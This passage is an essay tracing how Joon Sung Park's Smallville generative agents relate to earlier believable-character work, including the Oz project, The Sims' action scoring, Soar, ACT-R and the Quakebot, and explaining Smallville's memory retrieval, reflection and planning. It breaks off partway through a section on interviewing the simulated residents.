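# How Joon Sung Park places generative agents in the history of simulated people

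## Believable characters, from the Oz project to The Sims

Joon Sung Park is a computer scientist best known for generative agents, simulated people whose behaviour comes from a large language model. Such a model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so when given a description of a person and a situation, it can write what that person might plausibly say or do. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 of these simulated people into Smallville, an on-screen cartoon town, and gave each one a memory written in ordinary language. The residents got up, went to work and chatted. When the researchers gave one resident the idea of a Valentine's Day party, invitations spread through the town and some of the others turned up at the right time.

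According to his Stanford University profile page, *Joon Sung Park*, Park entered the university's doctoral programme in computer science in autumn 2020 and worked in both the human-computer interaction and natural language processing groups. Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang advised him. The three later founded Simile, a company that simulates people for business customers, and Park became its chief executive, as he recounts in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* (2026).

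Park has never presented generative agents as a wholly new idea. In an interview shortly after the paper appeared, PC Gamer's *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'* (2023), he said his field had long dreamed of believable agents but had half forgotten them, because the problem was too difficult and "we didn't have the right ingredient". His fullest account of this history is the related-work section of the 2023 paper, which runs from Disney films through game characters to cognitive architectures (proposals for the common machinery behind all thinking, such as Soar and ACT-R). The schedule for his autumn 2024 course, Stanford University's *CS 222* (2024), includes sessions on cognitive architectures, believability and agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following stated rules. The slides for a late lecture, Park's *Simulating Ourselves and Our Societies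 With AI* (2024), list The Sims, the film The Matrix and the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation side by side as examples of simulation. Judging by Buteau's summary in *Lessons from Joon Sung Park*, his dissertation tells a similar story of a long effort in human-computer interaction and cognitive modelling to build characters that keep up routines and relationships without brittle scripts. By the Sequoia interview, he was citing Schelling as the precedent.

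In this history, work on believable characters goes back to Joseph Bates, who led the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University from about the end of the 1980s. Park and his coauthors cite Bates, and Park assigned an article by Bates as required reading at Stanford, but he doesn't name Oz in the related-work section, the course schedule or either of the two interviews. He acknowledges a debt to the idea of believable characters and says much less about the programs that Bates's group wrote to carry it out.

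### Oz and the illusion of life

Bates opened *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994) with a passage by Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, two of Disney's early animators. They wrote that their kind of animation creates the illusion of life by producing drawings that "appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition". Bates wanted the same effect from a computer program that an audience could meet and talk to. He defined a believable agent as one that gives the illusion of life and so lets the audience suspend its disbelief, a definition quoted in a later survey page titled *Believable Agents*.

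In *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, Mateas (1999), a member of the Oz group who admitted the bias, describes a believable character as one who seems lifelike and whose actions make sense. The term misleads people, because it doesn't refer to whether an agent tells the truth. Nor does it mean realistic: Bugs Bunny is believable but not realistic. The group drew on the writings of animators and playwrights to list what such a character needs. It should have a personality that shows in everything it does, its own emotions, and drives that it pursues whether or not anyone is interacting with it. Both the character and its relationships should change over time. The last item, which Mateas labels the illusion of life, covers abilities that a human actor already has, such as perceiving, remembering, reacting quickly and doing several things at once.

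Emotion had a special place on the list. Readers call a character in a novel "flat" if it shows no feeling, and the Oz group expected players to react the same way, according to the project abstract *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama*. The group therefore built Em, an emotion system in which an artist could define a particular character's feelings.

Authors wrote the characters' behaviour in a programming language called Hap. Mateas explains it with the example of James Bond. The author first decides which high-level goals make Bond who he is, then writes several ways he might pursue each one. Each of these behaviours has conditions for when it is appropriate (what has just happened, how Bond feels, what is going on around him), and it may contain subgoals with behaviours of their own, down to how he opens a door. *Believable Agents* (Loyall 1997), a doctoral thesis that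 Bates supervised, describes how Hap runs a character. Hap keeps a tree of the character's current goals and the behaviours being used to pursue them. For each goal, Hap selects one behaviour whose conditions hold, and the steps of that behaviour become new branches. It then picks one step at the tips of the tree, partly by priority, and executes it. Success or failure passes back up the branches, and the cycle repeats quickly enough to control live animation.

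Loyall's main example is Wolf, one of the Woggles, simple creatures that hop, stretch and squash in a small animated world. Wolf's author wrote him behaviours for blinking, noticing threats and leading a game of follow-the-leader, and seven goals to choose from when he wants to amuse himself. His emotions depend on what happens to the goals that matter to him, including estimates of how likely they are to fail and who deserves the credit or blame. The emotions affect his style of acting and fade with time. Loyall says Wolf's personality is "everywhere", in the choice of activities, their conditions and priorities, and the emotions. The group distrusted the alternative, a general-purpose mind with dials for traits such as introversion and intuition. Mateas doubted that any number of dials could produce characters as different as Bambi and the Terminator.

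This is laborious, and the group knew why it was also hard in principle. A novelist chooses the events of a story and so can decide how a character reacts to each one. Loyall points out that someone writing an interactive character cannot control or know for certain what situations it will meet, and so has to supply some version of a whole personality in advance. Park and his coauthors raised more or less the same difficulty 26 years later in discussing open worlds, where a character may meet situations its author did not foresee.

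### How a Sim chooses what to do

The Sims, which the studio Maxis released in 2000, puts the player in charge of a household of simulated people. Its designer, Will Wright, got the idea for how they choose actions while working on SimAnt, a game about an ant colony. SimAnt's ants set their priorities by the pheromone markers around them, and household objects play the same role in The Sims. According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, the fridge broadcasts its ability to reduce hunger and the bed its ability to reduce tiredness.

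The objects appeal to a set of needs, which Maxis called motives. The first game had eight: hunger, hygiene, fun, energy, bladder, social, comfort and room (meaning tidy surroundings). According to a video essay transcribed on Amara, each runs from −100 to 100 and drains at its own rate. The motives also interact somewhat; for example, the bladder meter falls faster while a Sim is eating. A high hunger score means a Sim is well fed.

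A developer's account of the choice itself survives from October 1997, a little over two years before release. Doornbos (1997), in *Jefferson TDR*, an internal Maxis design document, describes a routine called "Find Best Action", which works like this:

1. Go through the objects in the world, skipping any that somebody is already using.
2. For each thing a person could do with an object, look up its advertisement: how much it promises to add to each motive, or take away. A small test can rule the action out for this Sim, or adjust the advertisement to suit the Sim's personality or relationship with the object.
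3. Work out the Sim's happiness now and its happiness if the promise came true. Happiness is an average across the motives, except that each motive has a cutoff above which more of it counts for nothing. The difference between the two figures is the action's overall score.
4. Shrink that score for distance, using the formula: final score = overall score ÷ (attenuation × distance + 1). Attenuation is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set for each action, and 0 means that distance doesn't matter.
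5. Sort the results and take the top one.

In an example with invented numbers, a Sim choosing what to do has hunger at −40, energy at 20 and fun at 60. Every cutoff is 60 and every attenuation is 0.1. The fridge offers 60 points of hunger, the sofa 50 points of energy and the television 40 points of fun.

| Action | Gain that counts | Overall score (gain ÷ 8 motives) | Distance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
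| Eat from the fridge | 60 (hunger from −40 to 20) | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 ÷ 2 = 3.75 |
| Nap on the sofa | 40 (energy from 20 to the cutoff at 60) | 5 | 2.5 | 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4 |
| Watch television | 0 (fun is already at its cutoff) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Sim naps because the sofa is close, even though food would do it more good. If the fridge were at a distance of 5, the meal would score 5 and the Sim would eat first. Once the nap has raised its energy to the cutoff, the sofa scores nothing, so the Sim eats next. The arithmetic produces a plausible domestic sequence without anyone having to script "nap, then eat."

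Wright recalls that in early versions almost anything the player did was worse than leaving the Sims on autopilot, so Maxis had the program choose at random from a handful of top-scoring actions. In the example, the Sim would then sometimes eat first.

The routine uses no information about the past or about anything beyond the next action. Doornbos left a note that the game might need some record of failed actions, since otherwise a Sim would probably keep choosing the same one. The Sun Journal reported that Wright wanted Sims in The Sims 2 to remember bad experiences and develop phobias from them. So game designers wanted characters with memories long before they had language models to build them with.

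### The case against writing behaviour by hand

Most game characters run on something even simpler, such as a finite-state machine or a behaviour tree. A finite-state machine is a list of states a character can be in, with rules for moving between them. A guard, for example, patrols until it sees the player, then chases, searches if it loses sight of the player, and then goes back to patrolling. The number of possible transitions grows quickly, from 20 with five states to 2,450 with 50, and somebody has to work out which of them make sense. A behaviour tree makes this more manageable by arranging the options in a hierarchy. The program works down from the top, testing conditions in order of importance, such as whether there is danger and, if not, whether there is a job to do, until it reaches an action. A behaviour tree is easier to extend than a finite-state machine, but a person still has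 to write every branch.

Park and colleagues group these methods together as rule-based approaches and call writing a character's behaviour by hand "the brute force approach". They grant that it is straightforward, remains dominant, and can handle rudimentary social interactions, as in the Mass Effect and Sims games. But they argue that nobody can write enough behaviour by hand to cover the breadth of what might happen in an open world. Characters therefore fail to show the full consequences of their interactions and can't carry out any procedure missing from their script. Francis, Mehta and Ram, working in the believable-agents tradition, had taken a similar view in *Emotional Memory and Adaptive Personalities*. They wrote that scripts and state machines can give a character emotion and personality for short encounters in restricted settings, but take a great deal of labour.

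The Sims fits this description only loosely. Its designers wrote every action by hand, but they didn't script when each one should happen. The instructions for using an object are stored in the object, so a designer who adds a piano gives every Sim a new pastime without changing the Sims. The complaint still applies to the objects, because a Sim can do with a piano only what the designer listed. It can't decide, for example, to block the door with the piano if the kitchen is on fire.

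How much that matters depends on what the characters are for. Park and colleagues report that many developers have moved on from the problem because they consider current methods cumbersome but good enough for the games people make. That seems right to me for games, or at least it fits the sales of The Sims, which together with its spin-offs had sold more than 36 million copies by the time of The Sims 2.

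Another way to avoid the handwork was to let the program learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever raises the score. AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft this way and OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, both to a level that Park and colleagues call superhuman. But these games define success, whereas a chat over breakfast has no obvious score to maximise. Even if it had one, a program that scored highly might be the wrong thing to want. Mateas had already argued in 1999 that AI research prizes competence, while a character can be clever or stupid as long as it is so in its own style.

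### What Smallville took from The Sims

Park and colleagues describe Smallville as "reminiscent of The Sims", and it resembles the game on the surface. Little figures walk between the houses, café and shops of a small town seen from above. The user watches, and can step in by changing the surroundings or giving a resident an instruction in plain English. For example, if the user sets a stove burning, the resident who sees it turns it off.

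Smallville's underlying design has very little in common with that of The Sims. Objects in The Sims carry a set of numbers and a procedure for using them, while those in Smallville carry a short description of their state. Park told PC Gamer that a cup on a table, for example, is simply "idle". The program adds whatever lies within a certain radius of a resident, along with what the resident is doing, to that resident's memory. It then selects the memories relevant to the moment, and the language model writes what the resident does next. The architecture's main parts are memory, reflection and planning. They don't include a hunger meter, so a resident eats breakfast because a person of that description plausibly would in the morning.

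The old method had one advantage, in that a Sim is tired only when its energy is low. PC Gamer's interviewer pointed out that a generative agent might say it slept well because people say such things, not because of anything that happened in the simulated world. Park agreed, and said the main challenge of the work was keeping the agents consistent with their own experience.

Generative agents do save labour, though. Park and his colleagues wrote one paragraph about each Smallville resident, giving an occupation and some relationships. To set up a party, they told one resident that she wanted to throw one. They estimate that in a traditional game they would have had to script tens of characters by hand.

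### From characters to proxies

Park and colleagues draw on Bates when they define believable agents as ones that provide "an illusion of life" and appear to decide and act "on their own volition". The wording lightly rearranges a sentence by the animators Thomas and Johnston, whom they cite along with Bates. A footnote compares the agents to animated Disney characters and denies that they have genuine agency, and Park told PC Gamer that a generative agent "plans" only in the sense in which Mickey Mouse plans a tea party. Bates would have had little to object to in this, since he also wanted agents that *seem* to think and feel.

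In the same passage of the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues add a goal that Oz did not have. They want believable agents to become "believable proxies of our behavior" in simulations of individuals and communities. A proxy can be judged by how faithfully it represents someone, but Mickey Mouse doesn't represent anyone. Mateas jokingly asks what general problem Mickey Mouse or Don Quixote solves, implying that there is none, and he lists realism among the goals of AI research that work on believable agents does not share. Yet several of the uses that Park and colleagues propose depend on some degree of realism, such as testing theories in social science or rehearsing a difficult conversation. A vivid character who behaves like no real person would succeed by Oz's standards but would be useless for either purpose.

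The lineage is partly defensible. The paper also proposes generative agents as game characters, and Bates's standard is enough for that purpose. Bates and Park also agree that how the behaviour strikes an observer matters, whatever is or isn't going on inside the program. And most of the Oz list (drives of one's own, relationships that change, a memory) could also describe the agents in Smallville.

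Park's agents and the Oz project's characters differ most visibly in personality. Park told PC Gamer that his agents often come out very polite and collaborative, which he attributed to the way OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT, and that this can go too far because real people argue. He was objecting to a lack of realism, whereas an Oz author would have objected that 25 courteous people are hard to tell apart. Mateas thought that general toolkits for lifelike movement might suit background characters, but that a main character needed an author's detailed control. By that standard, Smallville's residents are all background characters, which may be fine for studying how news of a party spreads but is less promising for drama.

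By 2024 Park was teaching believability and accuracy as distinct standards. The CS 222 session that assigned Bates's article was titled "Believability vs. Accuracy", and its other required reading was a paper on using language models to predict the results of social science experiments.

The disagreement over control is more basic, because it concerns whether writing behaviour by hand is a defect at all. Park and his coauthors treat it as a limit to overcome. But Loyall advised builders of believable agents that generality is "good computer science but bad believability", and Mateas objected to emergent behaviour, which nobody can predict without running the system, because it takes control away from the artist. In an Oz drama, somebody would have wanted to write the scene in which Maria, a resident of Smallville, asks out another resident, Klaus. When PC Gamer asked Park what had surprised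 him in Smallville, he said that nobody on the team had expected this and that it was fun to see.

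## Cognitive architectures and the game characters built on them

While the Oz group at Carnegie Mellon was writing characters one at a time, Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, was arguing there that a single set of mechanisms underlies everything the mind does. Psychologists had small, separate theories of remembering, reading, solving puzzles and so on. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell called for one theory to cover all of these. In *Cognitive Architectures*, a lecture from his 2024 Stanford course, Park teaches this book as the origin of the idea. He first discusses the programs that Newell wrote in the 1950s with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, including Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

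A cognitive architecture consists of the parts of a mind that stay the same whatever it is thinking about, such as which kinds of memory it has and how it uses them. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares these parts to the floors, rooms and doors of a building, as opposed to the furniture and people inside. An architecture does nothing useful until somebody supplies it with knowledge, and Park's complaint about the characters built this way is largely about that step.

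Newell also helped to create GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), which breaks a computer user's task into small steps to predict what the user will do and how long it will take. Park and colleagues suggest that generative agents reopen the questions about modelling users that GOMS first raised.

### One cycle of Soar

Soar began in the early 1980s as the doctoral thesis of John Laird, who worked on it with Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. It treats all goal-directed behaviour as a search through possible situations. At each step the program picks one operator, which is an action such as turning left, recalling a fact or fetching something from another room.

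An example from Laird, in *It Knows What You're Going To Do*, shows the machinery at work. Quake II is a shooting game in which players hunt each other through rooms and corridors, picking up weapons and health on the way. The Soar Quakebot, a program that plays as one of the fighters, is in a room when an opponent appears on the far side, heading north towards a health item. The cycle then runs as follows, in the order that Laird (2022) gives in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*:

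1. Perception enters working memory, which holds whatever Soar is currently dealing with. It now contains the opponent's position, health and weapon, alongside a map that the bot drew up while exploring.
2. Production rules (if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory) fire in parallel. Some propose operators, such as wandering, collecting items or predicting the enemy. The bot considers prediction only because this opponent is far away and facing in another direction. Other rules compare the proposals, and one of them ranks prediction above wandering and collecting.
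3. A fixed procedure reads these preferences and selects an operator, in this case prediction.
4. Rules for applying the selected operator fire. If the operator were "turn left", they would send a command to the game and that would be that. But no single rule can predict an opponent, so Soar reaches an impasse and opens a subproblem.
5. Inside the subproblem the same cycle runs on a rough copy of the opponent's situation, using the bot's own tactics. A player in that position would go down the hallway, take the health item and then wander off. The room to the north has only one exit, so the opponent will have to come back the same way.
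6. This prediction resolves the impasse. Further rules match it and propose an ambush, and the bot moves to a spot beside the door.

If the opponent turns round while the bot is predicting, the conditions for predicting no longer hold, and the bot can switch to attacking. Soar runs 30 to 50 cycles a second, so it can usually take several reasoning steps before the next game update.

Soar then turns the reasoning into a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back from the result to the facts it depended on, makes those facts the rule's conditions, and makes the result its action. One rule the Quakebot learned this way applies when the enemy has full health, carries the weakest gun and is in room 11, while the bot is two rooms from room 3. The bot then predicts that the enemy will enter room 3 by door 7. Working out a prediction can take the bot a few seconds, which is a long time in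 Quake, but the rule gives it the answer at once.

### Facts and procedures in ACT-R

The early architectures stored all their long-term knowledge as rules, which is awkward for plain facts. ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, stores facts separately from rules. In Quake, "there is a health item in the north room" would be a fact, and "if health is low and a health item's location is known, go there" would be a rule. ACT-R can apply the rule only after it retrieves the fact, so it needs a way to choose which of its many stored facts to retrieve.

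It gives each fact a level of activation. The base level depends on how often and how recently the fact has been of use:

B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Here t is the time since each use, d is the rate of decay, and the sum runs over all the uses. Take a fact that somebody used 1 hour ago and 4 hours ago, with d set to 0.5. The first use contributes 1^−0.5 = 1 and the second 4^−0.5 = 0.5, so B = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A rival fact with a single use an hour ago scores ln 1 = 0 and loses. If another three hours go by without any use, the first fact drops to about −0.13. (Measuring in minutes would shift every score by the same amount and leave the ranking alone.)

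The current context adds to this base level. In Laird's example, a person canoeing down a river who hears the word "bank" is more likely to think of the riverside than of money, because "river" is already active. Soar's developers later borrowed both mechanisms for its store of facts.

ACT-R exists mainly to explain psychological data and has a small part in Park's history. The 2023 paper mentions it once, as an inspiration for a third architecture, ICARUS, and the 2024 lecture shows it briefly beside GOMS.

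### Pilots and Quake players

Park and colleagues credit cognitive architectures with some of the earliest believable agents, and cite three examples. The most ambitious is TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated military pilots that Laird and others built in the 1990s. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that it could fly most of the missions that American forces fly in fixed-wing aircraft, take new orders in the air and coordinate with people. It flew every American fixed-wing aircraft in a continuous 48-hour training exercise in 1997. It has more than 8,000 rules, and Laird still counts it among the largest Soar systems ever built.

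Such pilots were useful to the military because training four people to fly an attack mission can take more than twenty aircraft plus air controllers, as Laird and van Lent (2000) explain in *Human-level AI's Killer Application*. But the simulators were expensive to work with and required a great deal of specialist knowledge, so in late 1997 the two researchers began looking for an alternative.

Laird and van Lent chose computer games. Their argument, which reached a wider audience in *AI Magazine* in 2001, starts from the fragmentation of AI into specialised fields. Hardly anyone was working on human-level intelligence, because hardly any application needed it and a narrow program was nearly always cheaper. They thought games would soon need it, since players wanted enemies and companions who behaved like people. A game also gave researchers a detailed world for $49.95 without the trouble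 of building cameras and robot arms, and expert players were easy to find. Park and colleagues cite this argument for games as a testbed, although Laird and van Lent distinguished their aim from Bates's. They wanted characters with deep knowledge and many abilities working together, whereas a façade of intelligence and a strong personality could be enough for Bates's Oz project.

The Quakebot came out of this programme. It has 100 operators and 715 rules, and its makers tested whether it seemed human. In *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, Laird and Duchi filmed five people and eleven versions of the bot playing against the same expert, then showed the tapes to eight judges, with three judges watching each tape. On a ten-point scale of humanness, the people averaged between 6.8 and 8.3, while the best bots reached 6.7. When asked whether each player was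 a person or a program, the judges took the bots for people 21 times out of 48. This was a pilot study with few judges, but one result fits what Mateas had said about competence. Improving the bot's aim from good to best raised its kills per death from 0.56 to 0.93, almost level with the expert, but lowered its humanness rating from 6.7 to 5.

ICARUS, which Pat Langley's group developed at Stanford, separates concepts from skills and ties both to perception and action. In *A Believable Agent for First-Person Shooter Games* (2007), Choi, Konik and colleagues used it for a character in the game Urban Combat. They attributed the character's believability partly to the way it learned as it went along.

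### How far these characters could go beyond their rules

In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues acknowledge that such agents were robust for their time and that the builders meant them to work in almost any open world. But they criticize the agents for acting only through procedures written by hand and for having no mechanism that might inspire them to seek new behaviour. They say this is why the agents were mostly used in confined settings such as shooting games and "blocks worlds", in which a program stacks toy blocks.

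The first criticism is close to the truth about the Quakebot. Laird and his students wrote all its knowledge of how to play as rules, and the standard version didn't use chunking because it did so little internal reasoning that there was little to store. The criticism fits ICARUS less well, since Langley reports that the architecture can learn whole hierarchies of skills from solving problems. He counts learning procedures as one of the field's clear successes.

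Soar has several ways to learn, including chunking, which can produce every kind of rule that Soar uses, even rules that propose an operator in a situation where it previously had none. But a new rule can only summarise reasoning that existing rules, memories and observations made possible. After a hundred games of Quake, the bot would predict faster and in more places, but it would still respond to its predictions only in the ways Laird gave it, such as lying in wait or grabbing the item first.

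Soar's reinforcement learning, which dates from about 2005, attaches numbers to operators and adjusts them according to reward. A bot could learn that ambushes bring more reward than chases. It couldn't learn to do something that no rule had proposed, and rules also determine its reward.

Soar has two further memories, semantic and episodic. Semantic memory holds facts, which a builder can load from an existing database or the agent can store as it runs. Episodic memory keeps a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision. The agent can look back through these snapshots to work out what its actions do, or where an earlier choice went wrong. This differs considerably from following a fixed script, and the 2023 paper's brief account of Soar omits it.

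A Soar agent named Rosie is the best counterexample to the charge that every procedure has to be programmed by hand. A person teaches Rosie a task in restricted English, and it generalises from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including sudoku and tic-tac-toe. It has also learned to navigate and make deliveries on a mobile robot, and to patrol and raise the alarm if there is a fire in simulation. But Laird concedes that Rosie doesn't get very far without close human guidance, and he marks Soar "no" for common-sense knowledge. After forty years of working on Soar, he most misses an ability to "bootstrap" itself from a modest stock of innate knowledge to competence across many tasks.

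Taken literally, the second criticism is wrong, because Soar has had a mechanism since the 1980s, the impasse, for seeking something to do when its rules run out. A narrower criticism is still serious. Soar can speed up, recombine and re-rank what people have given it, and it can learn new procedures from a patient teacher, but Laird's own account gives no case of it learning the wide range of everyday behavior by itself. A Soar agent that reached an impasse over breakfast would search its knowledge of breakfast, and people would have had to provide that knowledge or teach it.

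### "History repeats itself"

Park's lecture draws a parallel between this earlier work and the present. After a slide that reads "History repeats itself", the lecture first describes the period when scholars in psychology and AI began to propose that computers process information much as the human mind does. It then turns to the present, when scholars in human-computer interaction and AI propose that generative models encode humanlike behaviour and can produce it.

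On Park's account, each proposal led to the same two projects, using the machine to understand people and using it to build a general problem solver. He maps these onto two kinds of agent that researchers now build from language models. Simulation agents, such as the residents of Smallville, are meant to show how people might behave. Tool-using agents carry out tasks for a user, and his examples are AutoGPT, Devin and Rabbit. In an interview for Foundation Capital's *The Future of Generative AI Agents*, he described these as two separate communities and traced the tool-using kind back to Clippy, Microsoft Word's old paperclip assistant. He guessed that the two would eventually converge.

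The older field divided along roughly these lines. Laird describes Soar as mainly a means of building AI agents and ACT-R as mainly a means of modelling human thought. The division was never clean, since a TacAir-Soar pilot had to both complete its mission and fly it as a human pilot would. This overlap gives some support to Park's guess about convergence.

The parallel is weaker when it comes to understanding people. Newell's claim was about process. If Soar was right, the program's steps corresponded to steps in a person's mind, and a psychologist could test them against human timings and errors. The modern claim, as Park words it, is about behaviour, and a language model could write a plausible breakfast conversation without working anything like a person. Park's wording also shifts the subject from how the mind works to how people "form emergent behaviors" together, which is closer to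 sociology than to anything in *Unified Theories of Cognition*.

### Settling for good enough

Laird and van Lent had counted on the games industry because they believed that the race for better graphics was nearly over and that better AI would sell games next. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1* says this "didn't quite work out". The 2023 paper's comment about good-enough methods describes the same disappointment, and two of the works it cites there date from 2007 and 2012. Park gave a similar date when he told Stanford HAI, for *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), that researchers had abandoned the aim about ten years earlier because it was too difficult.

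That description is fair for believable game characters, but not for cognitive architectures, which researchers kept developing throughout. Laird's partial list of Soar projects includes simulated enemies for urban combat training in 2004. The later entries are mostly about other things, such as a liar's dice player, a model of how people solve word-association puzzles, a planner for robot arms, and Rosie.

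## What Park says language models add, and how Smallville tested it

A year before Smallville, Park and most of the same team tried using language models to help design online communities. Anyone who starts one has to guess how people will behave in it, and a few friendly test users won't behave like the trolls who turn up later. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to fill a planned community with invented members before any real ones joined.

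Their tool, SimReddit, imitates a community on the discussion site Reddit. The designer writes the community's goal, its rules, and names and short descriptions for about ten sample members. GPT-3 extends the list to a thousand members, then writes posts and replies in their names. In one run with no rules, a member described as "a bully and a troll" called impressionist painters "melancholic idiots". After the designer added the rule "be kind", the same member wrote only that they didn't like impressionists much.

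To test the realism, the researchers recreated 50 real communities that had opened after GPT-3's release, so the model could not have memorised them. Participants saw a real conversation beside an invented one and had to pick the real one. They mistook GPT-3's conversations for real ones 41% of the time, compared with 32% for conversations written by paid crowdworkers. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers withheld the community's goal and rules from GPT-3, its figure fell to 21%, which means that much of the realism depended on a good description of the setting.

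SimReddit's members had no past beyond the thread they were replying to. Park told Sequoia Capital that GPT-3 didn't follow instructions, and that the team needed odd tricks to get what they wanted from it. By the time of Smallville, developers had begun training models to follow instructions, which he says made it possible to build agents that reason about their memories.

### From a described moment to a life

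Park's case for language models starts from his complaint about behaviour written by hand. A language model has learned a wide range of human behaviour from its training text. If a prompt describes a narrow enough situation, such as a burning stove or a campaign for mayor, the model can supply a plausible next action. Park told Foundation Capital that this gives builders "a single ingredient", where they had previously needed a separate script for each case.

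*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the claim more exact. A production rule turns one state into another. A language model turns a text into the same text plus a continuation, and it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It therefore works like a huge set of production rules that nobody had to write. But people can't read these rules, so the resulting behaviour is harder to analyse or control than Soar's.

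However, a sequence of actions can be implausible even when each one is sensible on its own. Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus, a student in Smallville. If the program prompts the model for what Klaus should do at noon, at 12:30 and at 1 pm, he eats lunch three times.

Putting an agent's whole history into every prompt wouldn't have worked, because it was too long for the models of the time and irrelevant details can distract a model. Summarising the history loses too much. When the researchers summarised everything that had happened to Isabella, who runs the café, and asked what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborations and cleanliness. When they used a few well-chosen memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about her Valentine's Day party. The last step of the argument is therefore that a language model needs an architecture around it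 to select what matters. Later models accept far longer prompts, so the argument now depends more on the risk of distraction than on the limit on prompt length.

### Inside a Smallville resident

Each resident has a memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything it has observed, planned or concluded. The entries are plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". Before the model writes what a resident does or says, the program scores the memories:

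score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking out a crush an 8. To measure relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar they are. It then rescales each of the three measures so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights (the αs) are 1 in Smallville. The program puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

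Suppose a friend asks Isabella what she is looking forward to, and she has only three memories. The figures here are invented, and each arrow shows the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to hold a party | 30 | 0.860 → 0.47 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.8 → 1 | 2.22 |
| Hearing of a cousin's divorce | 60 | 0.740 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.17 | 1.17 |
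| Wiping the counter | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 1.00 |

The party memory ranks first, although it is neither the newest nor the most important. The unscaled recency score falls by only about a quarter over 60 hours, but the rescaled score falls from 1 to 0, so recency can count for as much as importance or relevance even in a short simulation.

With retrieval alone, residents generalise poorly. When the researchers asked Klaus which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. Reflection is meant to fix this. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the resident's latest 100 memories and prompts it for three general questions that those memories could answer. The program retrieves memories for each question, then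 prompts the model for conclusions and the numbers of the memories that support them. Klaus, for example, concludes that he is dedicated to his research. The program adds these conclusions to the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

The model plans a resident's day by dividing it first into five to eight parts, then into hours, then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. For Eddy, a music student, an afternoon of composing comes to include a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. At every step of the simulation, the program also uses the model to determine whether the resident should react to what it has just seen. If Eddy's father sees him walking, the father may ask about the composition, and the program then rewrites the rest of the father's plan.

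### What survives from Soar and ACT-R

Park and colleagues compare generative agents with cognitive architectures only in general terms. Going by their description of the older systems, generative agents keep the long-term memory and the cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, but store sentences instead of symbols and use a language model instead of hand-written procedures. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for his Stanford course, Park (2024) draws the cycle as perceive, retrieve and act, and cites Sumers and colleagues alongside a 1983 book that Newell co-wrote.

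Sumers and colleagues match language-model agents to cognitive architectures in more detail. They use Soar as their main example of a cognitive architecture, then sort the parts of several language-model agents, including Smallville's, under similar headings.

| Part | Soar | Smallville |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of events | Snapshots of past situations | Observations, as sentences |
| General knowledge | Facts in semantic memory | Reflections, as sentences |
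| Knowing what to do | Production rules | The language model and the program's code |
| Choosing an action | Rules propose and compare several | The model proposes one |

The last two rows complicate Park's criticism that older agents couldn't go beyond their procedures. Soar can write new rules for itself through chunking. A Smallville resident can add to its memories, but it can't change the language model or the code, so it never turns a solution into a lasting procedure. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) points out that the framework Sumers and colleagues propose has no formal equivalent of chunking either. In this respect Smallville's residents learn less than a Soar agent can, but they can manage without chunking because they start with far more knowledge.

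Park doesn't relate his retrieval score to ACT-R's activation formula, though the two are closely similar. Both favour recent memories and ones that fit the current context. Smallville's score adds an importance rating but ignores how often a memory has been recalled. If Isabella has recalled the party ten times and the divorce once, both most recently at noon, the two memories get the same recency score. In ACT-R, the party would score much higher.

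Ordinary language makes all this easy to build, but it removes some safeguards. Soar and ACT-R keep different kinds of memory apart by design. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), agents built on language models often store a skill, a fact and a past event as the same kind of text with different tags. Smallville's agents, for example, keep observations, conclusions and plans in one list and rank them by one score. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticises the framework of Sumers and colleagues for having no separate rules for facts, which should stand until better evidence replaces them, and experiences, which should normally fade.

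Sumers and colleagues cite work that combines the traditions the other way round, by putting a language model inside a traditional cognitive architecture. The model is there to supply knowledge that people would otherwise have to write.

### Interviewing the residents

For their first evaluation, Park and colleagues let the town run for two game days and then interviewed the residents. They wrote 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, they asked residents what they would do if their breakfast were burning.

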